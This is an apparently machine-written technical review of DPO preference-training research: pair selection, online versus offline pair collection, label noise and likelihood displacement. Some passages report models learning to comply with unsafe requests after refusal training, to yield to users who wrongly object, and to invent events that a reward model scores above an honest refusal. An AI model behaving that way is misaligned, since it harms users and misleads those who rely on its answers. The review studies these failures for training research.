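Feng and colleagues tested PILAF on Llama-3.1-8B with β set to 0.1, using a reward model in place of human labellers. After a second round of training, they compared each policy's average reward and KL divergence from the reference policy.

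| Sampling method | Reward | KL | Reward − 0.1·KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary samples | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 |
| Best and worst of eight, ranked by implicit reward | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 |
| One from the policy, one from the reference | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 |

PILAF matched the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. But the same reward model labelled the pairs and scored the results, so the test does not show whether people would prefer the new policy.

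Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, address the first round, before any labels exist. They propose generating more responses to each prompt and labelling only some of the possible pairs (ten responses make 45). For each pair, their method calculates how the implicit reward gap would change with the model's parameters. It combines these effects in an information matrix, which measures how precisely a set of labels would determine the parameters in each direction. It then chooses how often to select each pair so as to reduce the expected shortfall on the RLHF objective.

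For example, suppose there are two parameters, each pair informs only one of them, and an error in the first increases the loss nine times as much as an equal error in the second. The best split of 100 labels is then 75 for the first and 25 for the second, because each parameter's share should be proportional to the square root of its weight in the loss. The expected loss is 20% lower than with an even split.

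Han and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds on the policy's shortfall. They also report that their designs needed fewer labels than common selection rules on film reviews and Anthropic's dialogue data. Their theory assumes that labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the policy can express the reward. If either assumption fails, the pairs that are most informative in theory may not produce the best model.

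### A good ranking rule can build poor pairs

A developer who already has a rule for selecting the best answer may want to use it to build pairs as well. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, found that this can work badly. In their main task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model generates engine designs, which must be feasible and meet a target for mass. One learned score estimates feasibility and another estimates how well the mass fits. The researchers ranked candidates by

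w × feasibility score + mass score

They compared several values of w against a gate, which removes designs with low feasibility scores and ranks the rest by mass. They used each rule to build 4,000 pairs from the same candidates. After training, the same selector picked one of 16 designs from each model, and they measured how often that design met both requirements.

| Rule for building pairs | Feasibility: chosen minus rejected | Mass error: rejected minus chosen | Pairs shared with the gate | Success rate |
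|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0.48 | 0.63 | 100% | 0.758 |
| w = 1 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 10% | 0.596 |
| w = 0.005, tuned for selection | 0.13 | 0.82 | 21% | 0.571 |
| w = 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 15% | 0.770 |

In a separate test of selection alone, a weight of 0.005 captured 88% of the possible benefit of choosing among 16 candidates, compared with 92% for the gate and 10% for a weight of 1. Yet the weight of 0.005 produced the worst pairs of the four rules.

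Selecting an answer requires only the top-ranked response, but building a pair also requires a lower-ranked response to reject. With so little weight on feasibility, the chosen and rejected designs differed mainly in mass, so DPO learned little about feasibility. A weight of 0.1 gave clear differences in both mass and feasibility and matched the gate's success rate, although it shared only 15% of the gate's pairs.

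This suggested a general rule of choosing the weight that gives a strong contrast on every requirement. Cieślak and Łubiński preregistered a test of one version of the rule on programs for processing heart signals, and that version failed to match the gate in any of three model families. Only the Phi result was informative, with success rates of 0.523 for the rule and 0.715 for the gate. In the other two families, even the gate did no better than one fixed program that ignored the task's requirements. The weight tuned for selection matched the gate in this test, but at least 80% of its pairs were the same as the gate's. Measuring the contrast on each requirement can therefore reveal an obvious imbalance, but a trial run is still needed.

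### What released models used

Openly documented models have used both judged pairs and pairs based on model size.

| Model | Chosen response | Rejected response | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | The highest-scoring response from a group of models | A lower-scoring response | GPT-4o |
| Olmo 3 Think | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | Model size |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, first half | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | Model size |
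| Olmo 3 Instruct, second half | The winner from 23 models | The loser | GPT-4.1 |

Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter recipe uses about 271,000 prompts, and Geng and colleagues estimate that its GPT-4o labels cost about $10,000. To see how much the labels mattered, they had GPT-4o judge their own pairs, in which they had labelled the response from Qwen 2.5 3B as better than the one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of these size-based labels. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size-based labels, so using GPT-4o as a judge brought no overall benefit for these two models.

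Judged pairs may still be safer. Tülu 3's original DPO stage slightly reduced the model's tendency to give in to a user who wrongly objects. This tendency more than doubled when Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the responses, using Qwen3-32B for the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B for the rejected one.

For Olmo 3 Think, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, the developers paired responses by model size, partly because few other models published their reasoning. The main evidence for this choice, reported in *Olmo 3* (2025), is that further supervised training on Qwen3-32B's responses made the model worse, while DPO on 200,000 pairs matching those responses with Qwen3-0.6B's improved it on many benchmarks. For the 7-billion-parameter version, DPO raised the score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 57.6 to 62.7 and on the LiveCodeBench programming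 test from 67.8 to 75.1. Some scores fell, including the one on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, from 77.9 to 75.9.

The developers filtered only the chosen responses, reasoning that errors in a rejected response can provide a useful contrast. They also tuned the number of pairs along with the learning rate, because stopping early proved important. For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a written chain of reasoning, they had enough models available to add judged pairs. They found that the two kinds complemented each other and used about 125,000 pairs of each, plus 10,000 from longer conversations.

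## Deciding whether to collect fresh pairs during training

Standard DPO trains on preference pairs collected before the run begins, but a developer can also make new pairs from the policy as it changes. Researchers usually call this online DPO if new pairs arrive at every step, and iterative DPO if they arrive in a few large rounds. Fresh pairs have worked better than pairs collected beforehand in most published comparisons, but they require generation and labelling throughout training. They can also make the result worse if the starting model is weak or the labeller is unreliable.

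### The loop

Each round has four steps:

1. Sample two or more responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Have people, a reward model or another language model judge them.
3. Pair a better response with a worse one, usually the highest- and lowest-scoring.
4. Update the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss, then return to the first step.

The loop brings back several parts of RLHF that DPO had removed.

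| Ingredient of RLHF | In online or iterative DPO |
|---|---|
| Sampling during training | Returns |
| Scoring of new responses | Returns |
| Separate reward model | Returns, unless people or another language model judge the responses |
| KL penalty on the policy's own samples | Returns in part |
| Critic | Stays out |

Collecting fresh pairs only partly restores the KL penalty, because the loss still compares two responses and never penalises one on its own. But the responses now come from the policy, so probability can't shift unnoticed to text outside the data. In the earlier example, the pairs never included the third response, so DPO could give it 10% of the probability without raising the loss. If a developer draws two responses from that policy, exactly one will be the third response 18% of the time. Labellers can then reject it, and training on that pair lowers its probability.

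Using a separate reward model to label fresh pairs also lets overseers test its scores before the policy learns from them. DPO alone doesn't allow this check because it trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

Collecting fresh pairs during training takes more time than using a fixed set. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, trained Pythia-2.8B in 0.92 hours with offline DPO and 2.67 hours with three rounds of iterative DPO. Using human labellers would add a wait between rounds.

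Generation is especially expensive for research agents, whose responses include long series of searches and other actions. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes a compromise in which its developers sampled several attempts at each task from the starting model, paired the two best with the two worst, and trained on about 21,000 such pairs without sampling again. These pairs match the policy at the start of training but become less typical of it later. A developer can therefore train on the model's own responses without refreshing them.

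### How each round can improve the next

Kim and colleagues attribute the advantage of fresh pairs to coverage. The closer a policy is to the best one, the more informative its responses are about the best one, so each successful update improves the data for the next.

Their main proof uses a simplified policy, in which a fixed list of features φ describes each response and training sets only the weights θ:

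π_θ(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)·exp( θ·φ(x,y) )

The error r is the distance between the current weights and those of the best policy. Coverage C(r) is the largest factor by which any combination of features can vary more under the best policy than under a policy at distance r from it. It equals 1 when r is zero and is never more than e^(2r). After a round with n labelled pairs, Kim and colleagues show that the new error satisfies

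(new error)² ≤ A·C(old error) / n

where A stands for the remaining constants and a logarithm. A smaller error makes C smaller, which makes the next error smaller again.

Suppose the starting model is at distance 3 from the best policy, C(r) is exactly e^(2r), the actual error equals the bound, and the batch size is just large enough for the first round to reduce the error to 1. The table compares fresh batches with batches that all come from the starting model.

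| Batches labelled | Error with fresh batches | Error with all batches from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.057 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.053 | 0.50 |

Offline training would need about 360 batches to reach the error that the loop reaches in four. The fourth fresh batch hardly helps, because coverage is already close to 1 and the batch size now sets the limit.

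In general, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round until it reaches that limit, provided that the batches are large enough. If C is the coverage of the starting model, R its greatest possible distance from the best policy and ε the error the developer wants, the number of labels needed is roughly

offline: C/ε²

on-policy: the larger of R²/ε² and C·ln(R/ε)

The offline figure is a lower bound for any method that learns from the starting model's responses. With C at 10,000 and R at 5, and leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the formulas give:

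| Target error | Offline labels | On-policy labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 16,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 million | 39,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 million | 250,000 |
| 0.001 | 10 billion | 25 million |

These numbers are useful only for comparing how the two methods scale. For a rough result, fresh pairs have no advantage, because the first batch has to come from the starting model and be large enough to make up for its poor coverage. For a precise result, the advantage levels off at a factor of C/R², or 400 here. Kim and colleagues call the separation exponential, but this describes only the factor that multiplies C, which is 1/ε² offline and a logarithm on-policy. Both totals eventually grow in proportion to 1/ε².

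The theory also suggests how to divide a labelling budget. The batch needed to shrink the error by a given factor is proportional to C(r)/r². If C(r) = e^(2r), this ratio is about 45 at a distance of 3, 7 at a distance of 1 and 122 at a distance of 0.1. A developer may therefore do best with large batches early, when coverage is poor, smaller ones in the middle, and large ones again at the end, when precision matters.

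The proof depends on strong assumptions. Preferences must follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the simplified policy must be able to express the best one. The labels must come from the true preference probabilities, or the policy converges to whatever the labeller prefers. β must be small enough relative to R, or another large constant appears. The offline bound also assumes that the starting model wrote the pairs. If a different model wrote them, Kim and colleagues replace C with that model's coverage, which may be much better. The result therefore doesn't imply that a model's own responses are better than those of a stronger model.

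When coverage is poor, they propose taking half of each batch from the policy and half from a fixed set of responses chosen in advance to vary every feature. In theory, this needs only two rounds and removes the dependence on C. They did not test it on a language model, where nobody has a ready list of the relevant features.

### What the experiments compare

Kim and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B to summarise Reddit posts, using a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model to label the pairs. On-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds, across five repeated runs. Offline DPO, which made five passes over the pairs from the first round, levelled off or got worse after the first pass.

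In a general chat experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and UltraFeedback prompts, three passes of offline DPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 32.0 to 41.3. On-policy DPO scored 39.8, 43.2 and 45.4 after its first, second and third rounds, so it needed two rounds to overtake offline DPO.

In both experiments, the loop used more labels as well as fresher responses. Five rounds of new pairs contain five times as many labels as five passes over one set, whereas the theory compares the methods with equal numbers of labels. The results show that the loop is worth running when labels cost almost nothing, as they do with a reward model, but not how much of the gain would remain with a fixed number of human labels.

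Earlier studies had found the same advantage. Kim and colleagues based their summarisation test, in which an AI judge labels the model's new responses, on one that Guo and others published in 2024. They report that their results agree with the earlier findings. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, tested several explanations and concluded that neither the coverage nor the quality of offline data alone could account for the gap. Policies trained offline were better than those trained online at telling which of two responses was preferred, but worse at writing responses. Tajwar and others (2024) argued that online training helps most when the responses with the highest rewards are not in the data.

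### Why labels without new information can help

Collecting fresh pairs during training is easiest to justify when people label the new responses, because each round then adds information about what they want. Often, though, the labeller is a reward model trained on the same offline pairs. The data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, implies that its labels can't contain any information about human preferences that those pairs lacked.

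In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy and colleagues tested whether collecting fresh pairs during training helps even when the reward model that ranks them is trained on the same human labels as offline DPO. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts with and without fresh pairs, using the same DPO loss, settings and starting checkpoint. The reward model was the same network with one added layer. To make the fresh pairs, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy and paired the one the reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest.

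Online DPO outperformed offline DPO when both were trained for the same number of steps. A round of online DPO also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, even though nobody had supplied more labels. The offline baseline was well tuned, and all results come from three random seeds.

Swamy and colleagues then tried to rule out other explanations for the gain. Nearly tripling the number of prompts changed the win rate very little, which counts against the idea that extra examples simply made training easier. If the reward model benefited from the variety of the human-labelled data, the gain should have disappeared when the starting model wrote every response. Under that condition, a round that began from the starting model only matched offline DPO, but a round that began from the offline DPO policy still showed a gain.

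The remaining explanation is that a reward model is easier to learn than a policy. A reward model was more accurate on held-out pairs than the implicit reward of a policy trained on the same data. It was also better at picking the best of many new summaries, and a reward model much smaller than the policy picked almost as well as one of equal size. Swamy and colleagues conclude that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. The first stage finds a simple rule for judging, and the second then has to consider only policies that do well by such a rule, whereas offline DPO has to search among all policies at once.

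Razin and colleagues' experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, described earlier, counts against this explanation. Swamy and colleagues' result is strong evidence that the judge matters in summarisation, but the cause of the judge's advantage is less certain.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much a separate judge contributes when the policy never sees a new response. They first used a large reward model to define the true preferences, so that they could check every method against them. They then trained a smaller reward model on the resulting pairs and used its predicted probabilities to soften the labels in offline DPO. If the reward model predicts that 70% of judges would prefer the chosen response, the target for that pair becomes

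α + (1 − α) × 0.7

where α is a setting between 0 and 1, and 1 gives ordinary DPO. Offline DPO won 63.3% of comparisons on average, the softened version 68.0% and iterative DPO 72.7%. About half of the gap therefore closed without any new responses. Zhang and colleagues call their method comparable to iterative DPO, but it is still 4.7 points behind, and its 1.55 hours of training is closer to offline DPO's cost. On UltraFeedback, softened labels added 2.5 points for Mistral-7B and 1.1 for Llama-3-8B.

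The reward model may outperform the implicit reward because it is less likely to learn the errors in a real dataset. With the same network and training, the implicit reward could memorise labels that had been flipped at random, while the reward model stayed at chance.

### When the labeller is wrong

The same study shows how much the loop depends on its judge. Zhang and colleagues flipped a share of the preference labels and trained every method, including the reward model, on the altered labels. The table gives average win rates.

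| Labels flipped | Offline DPO | Offline DPO with softened labels | Iterative DPO after rounds 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 68.0 | 41.2, 61.8, 72.7 |
| 30% | 49.1 | 59.6 | 40.9, 44.2, 54.4 |
| 45% | 37.6 | 39.9 | 19.3, 12.8, 11.3 |

With 30% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO still beat plain offline DPO, but not the softened version of offline DPO. With 45% flipped, it made the model much worse than it was before training. In each round, the reward model scores several new responses and picks the highest and lowest. If its scores are mostly wrong, the policy learns to write responses that the reward model overrates, and the next round contains more of them. Offline DPO learns from the same bad labels but can't add new ones during training.

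Even without noise, iterative DPO performed worse than offline DPO until the third round. Each round used only a third of the prompts, so a developer who judged the method after one round would have rejected it.

A judge that is accurate at first may also become less reliable as the policy's responses change. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses small language models to label pairs for larger ones. This works well offline, but the paper warns that it may do poorly in an online loop unless the judge is updated as the policy changes. A developer can test for this by having people label a small sample of pairs from each round and measuring how often the judge agrees with them.

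### When offline pairs are better

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that whether fresh pairs work better depends on the starting model. They trained three models for two rounds. Each round used either UltraFeedback's existing responses or the policy's own. The preference model PairRM labelled all the pairs. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores.

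| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Offline | None | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | None | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Offline | Offline | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Offline | On-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy | Offline | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

In the first round, on-policy pairs, which are built from the model's own responses, improved Llama-3 three times as much as offline pairs did. They improved Zephyr, a supervised model with no earlier preference training, less than half as much as offline pairs did. After one offline round, though, on-policy pairs improved Zephyr by 12.5 points, compared with 3.0 for offline pairs. Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, never did better with on-policy pairs.

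Sun and colleagues propose that preference training has two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the model rarely writes good responses and learns most from varied examples. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it already writes reasonable responses and learns most from high-quality ones.

Zephyr was trained on a third dataset, written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to separate the effect of variety from the effect of who wrote the responses. These responses were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. Training on them at the start added 5.4 points, against 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After an offline round, it added 8.6 points, against 3.0. Zephyr wrote neither dataset, so whether the policy wrote the responses can't be the only cause of this pattern. But the two datasets also differ in style and length, and the test used a single model.

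The proposal includes a practical test for the boundary between the stages. For each prompt, a labeller compares each of two responses from the policy with each of two from the offline dataset, making four comparisons. If the policy's responses win more than half of all comparisons, training uses on-policy pairs. Otherwise, it uses the offline ones.

At the start, the policy's responses won 62% of comparisons with the offline dataset's responses for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. Zephyr's share rose to 66% after its offline round, and on-policy pairs were then better, as the test predicted. (One table caption defines the score as the offline dataset's share, but the reported values fit the policy's share.) Sun and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B. Across the five models, the test correctly predicted the better source of pairs in 14 of 15 cases. Some of these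 cases are weak evidence because Phi-2 and Pythia-6.9B never scored above 7, and their scores with the two sources often differed by less than one point.

With DPO, the test failed only for Zephyr after an on-policy round. Zephyr's responses won 58% of comparisons, but offline pairs then improved it by 8.5 points and on-policy pairs by only 5.5. When Sun and colleagues corrected for length, the on-policy responses won only 46%, so a labeller that favours long answers can skew the test. When they replaced DPO with SLiC-HF, the test recommended switching Llama-3 from offline to on-policy pairs, but the switch cut its score from 28.9 to 12.7.

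The test compares the quality of responses as judged by the labeller, despite the talk of variety. In effect, the recommendation is to use the policy's responses once they are better than the ones already available. This fits the coverage theory, because a weak model's first batch contains few good responses and the loop starts slowly or not at all, while an offline dataset from stronger models may cover good responses from the start.

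### Fresh rejected responses with fixed chosen ones

A simpler form of the loop keeps a fixed set of good chosen responses and samples only the rejected ones from the current policy. It needs no judge, because the policy's response is always labelled as rejected. When β is small, this method is close to supervised fine-tuning (see the previous section).

The rejected responses still have a small effect. A pair's weight is slightly higher if its rejected response has become more likely than under the reference, so training pushes harder against such responses. Pan, Cai and colleagues show that the gradient is therefore close to that of

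(β/2) × [ supervised loss on the chosen responses + (β/2)·KL( π ‖ π_ref ) ]

When β is 0.1, the KL penalty has only 0.05 times the weight of the supervised loss. The fresh rejected responses therefore add a weak form of the penalty that offline DPO lacks, but they don't teach the policy which of its own responses are better. Swamy and colleagues prove an exact version of the result for SPIN, a related method that uses supervised examples as the chosen responses. If SPIN's loss is linear, its average gradient equals that of supervised fine-tuning.

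Experiments support this. On Open Assistant 2, this form of DPO scored 19.0 on AlpacaEval 2 and further supervised fine-tuning scored 18.7, an even smaller gap than on UltraFeedback. Offline DPO with the same chosen responses and the worst available rejected ones scored 20.9 on Open Assistant 2, and on UltraFeedback it scored only about a point below this form, so sampling new rejected responses helped little or not at all. A developer who generates new responses should also use a judge, so that some of the policy's responses can be labelled as preferred.

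### Mixing the policy's responses with better ones

A small share of on-policy data can be enough. Pan, Cai and colleagues mixed on-policy responses into two versions of UltraFeedback, one with good chosen responses and one with poor ones.

| On-policy share | AlpacaEval 2, good chosen responses | AlpacaEval 2, poor chosen responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.5 | 25.8 |
| 10% | 39.4 | 27.7 |
| 20% | 39.2 | 27.4 |

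Raising the on-policy share to 10% added 4.9 points with good chosen responses and 1.9 with poor ones, and raising it to 20% added nothing more. The mixture also raised the score on school mathematics by about a point in the better dataset, but lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 58.6 to 56.7. The researchers kept the share low because earlier work had found that too much on-policy data can make training unstable. But Kim and colleagues and Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3 entirely on on-policy data without instability, so 10% is a reasonable starting point rather than a limit.

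Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, have a stronger model write the first few tokens of each response and the policy write the rest. They sample five responses per prompt this way, and a reward model picks the best and worst. They aim to gain some of the stronger model's quality without training the policy on text it would hardly ever write.

The measure for the second part divides each token's probability under the policy by the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at that point, then takes the geometric mean over the response. A value near 1 means the response looks like the policy's own. The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B-it, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the stronger model.

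| Responses | Average reward | Similarity to the policy's own | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8 |
| Policy | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4 |
| Stronger model's opening, policy's continuation | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9 |

The combined responses kept three quarters of the stronger model's reward advantage and lost almost none of the similarity. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the scores in the same order were 46.9, 48.1 and 50.6. Openings of only two to ten tokens worked best, since longer ones made the responses less like the policy's own and added little reward.

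A few tokens can decide what kind of answer follows. In one example, the policy declined a request to describe a specific event, but after the opening "A few years ago" it wrote a detailed account and received a higher reward. The example also suggests a risk, since a reward model may score an invented event above an honest refusal. Wang and colleagues did not test safety. They tuned the learning rate for their own method but used published settings for the on-policy baseline, so some of the improvement may come from that tuning.

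They also found an exception that supports Sun and colleagues. For a lightly trained version of Mistral-7B, complete responses from the stronger model were better than the policy's own. Similarity to the policy seems to matter less when the policy has had little training and its own responses are poor.

### Conditions that favour each choice

| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| The labeller prefers the available dataset's responses to the policy's | Train offline first, then compare the sources again |
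| The labeller prefers the policy's responses, even after correcting for length | Collect on-policy pairs |
| A reliable reward model makes labels cheap | Run several rounds, with fresh responses in each |
| Labels are very noisy, or the labeller can't follow the policy as it changes | Stay offline, and consider softened labels |
| Each response is expensive to generate | Sample one batch from the starting model and reuse it |
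| A much stronger model is available, but the policy is already well trained | Mix in some on-policy pairs, or let the stronger model write only the openings |

Comparing the policy's responses with those in the dataset is a sensible first step, because it takes only a few hundred prompts and no training. If the comparison favours on-policy pairs, the developer should plan for at least two or three rounds, because a single round often does no better than offline training. People should check a sample of the labels before each new round, and the developer should stop collecting automatic labels if they start to agree less often with people's judgements.

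## Recognising a run that has gone wrong

A falling DPO loss shows that training is separating the two responses in each pair, but not that the model is improving. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it also falls when both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's log-probability falls further. Developers need other measurements to tell a good run from a bad one.

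### Two policies with the same loss

Suppose the reference gives a 100-token chosen response a log-probability of −100 and the rejected response −105, and β is 0.1.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Implicit rewards | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −100 | −105 | 0 and 0 | 0.69 |
| Policy that raises the chosen response | −95 | −125 | +0.5 and −2.0 | 0.08 |
| Policy that lowers both | −120 | −150 | −2.0 and −4.5 | 0.08 |

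The two trained policies have the same loss, although one makes the chosen response about 150 times more likely than before and the other makes it about 485 million times less likely.

Any single long response has a very low probability, and the chosen one started at only about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Its fall matters because other tokens gain the probability that its own tokens lose. In the last row, the probability of a typical token in the chosen response drops from 0.37 to 0.30. The answers stay about as good if the tokens that gain probability express the same idea in other words, but the model's behaviour changes if they begin a different kind of answer.

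### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a run in which the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss. They consider it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

Training on a single prompt with one-token answers produced the catastrophic kind. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. The table shows the largest fall during DPO training, averaged over ten runs, each with a different prompt.

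| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes", and "Yes" after a space |

The fall in the last row is the largest but is harmless, because the tokens that gained probability mean the same as the chosen one. In the other rows, the two answers in each pair had similar meanings, and tokens with the opposite meaning gained probability.

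Earlier work had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, to training with many examples or long responses, or to the supervised stage before DPO. This experiment shows that none of these is necessary for it. Displacement also occurred in base models that had not gone through the supervised stage, and with IPO in place of DPO.

### Why similar responses cause it

Pal and others proposed in 2024 that displacement comes from pairs with a small edit distance, where changing a few words turns one response into the other. Words before the first difference have the same context in both responses, so the upward and downward pushes on their probabilities cancel. Words after it have nearly the same context, and a small imbalance between the pushes can lower the probability of words in the chosen response.

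Razin and colleagues look at the model's internal representations instead. A language model represents the text so far as a vector, and gives each possible next token a logit by multiplying that vector by the token's own vector. For a pair of single tokens, DPO moves the text's vector in the direction

(vector of the chosen token) − (vector of the rejected token)

Every token whose vector points in that direction gains, whether or not it resembles the chosen token. A made-up example with two features, negativity and emphasis, shows the result of a large step. The example keeps the token vectors fixed, although real training changes them too.

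| Token | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 0) | −2 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Never | (1.5, 1) | −7 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Yes | (−1, 0) | +2 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The step direction is (−0.5, −1), towards less negative and less emphatic tokens. The loss improves because "No" gains a lot on "Never", but "Yes", the least negative token, gains the most.

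For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score that a developer can compute before training, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let H_c be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the positions of the chosen response, and H_r the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

CHES = H_c · H_r − ‖H_c‖²

A high score means the rejected response's sum points in much the same direction as the chosen response's sum and is at least about as large. Computing the score takes one pass through the data and no training.

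To test it, they sorted UltraFeedback pairs by score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. The likelihood of the chosen responses fell further in groups with higher scores, and rose in the groups with the lowest scores. Edit distance did not predict the falls. But UltraFeedback's responses come from many different models, so few of its pairs are likely to be near-copies. Edit distance may still matter for near-copies, such as a solution paired with a version containing one wrong step.

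A longer rejected response also raises the plain score, because almost all the internal vectors point in broadly similar directions. Developers who filter pairs by score should use the length-normalised version, or they will mostly remove pairs with long rejected responses.

### Training on refusals that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often. They took prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and had each model write two responses to each. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one of the two was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, the reward model PairRM picked the better one.

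| Refusal rate on the training prompts | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on prompts held back from training. Both models already refused most requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Training taught the models to prefer one refusal to the other, as in the earlier example of "No" and "Never", and compliance became more probable. Training only on pairs of two non-refusals also reduced refusals.

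Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores reversed the result, making refusals more common than before training. Training on fewer pairs cannot fully explain this, because less training by itself would leave the refusal rate near its starting point. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more made refusals fall again. Most of the pairs kept had one refusal and one non-refusal, so a developer could get much of the benefit by discarding pairs in which both responses refuse or both comply.

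Refusal rates can also fall for other reasons. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares two models, one that finished pretraining on web text and one that finished on safety-related text. DPO on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, lowered refusal of unsafe requests by 9.1 percentage points in the web-text model and 6.8 in the other. The starting model therefore affects how far refusal rates fall, but the comparison does not show whether the cause was displacement or, more simply, that users preferred answers to refusals.

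### Squeezing probability onto the likeliest outputs

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain displacement through the softmax. If a gradient step of size η lowers the log-probability of one token, the logits change as follows:

rejected token: −η × (1 − its probability)
every other token: +η × its own probability

The most likely token therefore gets the largest increase. The table shows a step with η = 2 applied to an unlikely token, D, and to the most likely token, A.

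| Token | Before | After pushing D down | After pushing A down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Pushing down D, which had a probability of only 0.01, raises A's probability by 0.17, nearly all of it from B and C. Pushing down A instead spreads probability over the alternatives. Ren and Sutherland call the concentration on A the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the rejected response was already unlikely, which is common when other models wrote the pairs.

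If the chosen and rejected tokens are alternatives at the same position, the upward push on the chosen token cancels this general effect, and only those two logits change. Squeezing therefore occurs only after the responses have diverged, when the rejected tokens follow different text from the chosen ones. It cannot explain the test with "No" and "Never", where both tokens are alternatives at one position and "No" was already the likeliest. The two accounts are better seen as describing separate causes than as rival explanations of one effect.

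To find where the probability went, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the probabilities of many kinds of response. The chosen responses, the rejected ones and paraphrases of both all became less likely. The researchers also recorded the most likely next token at each position in the chosen response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. A model that concentrates probability on its most likely tokens may repeat phrases. Most DPO runs make only one to three passes, so they should show a weaker effect.

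*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds to this account that squeezing strengthens itself, because rejected responses become less likely as training goes on. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports squeezing in models that process images and text, and attributes it to rejected responses that are too easy to reject. DPO's weighting often doesn't shrink the downward push on these responses enough. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, where downward pushes make errors grow fastest. To counter this, it proposes an optimiser that favours flatter regions.

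Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to fine-tune on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely. This makes the starting model slightly worse: it won 47% of comparisons with a normally fine-tuned one. But after four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude.

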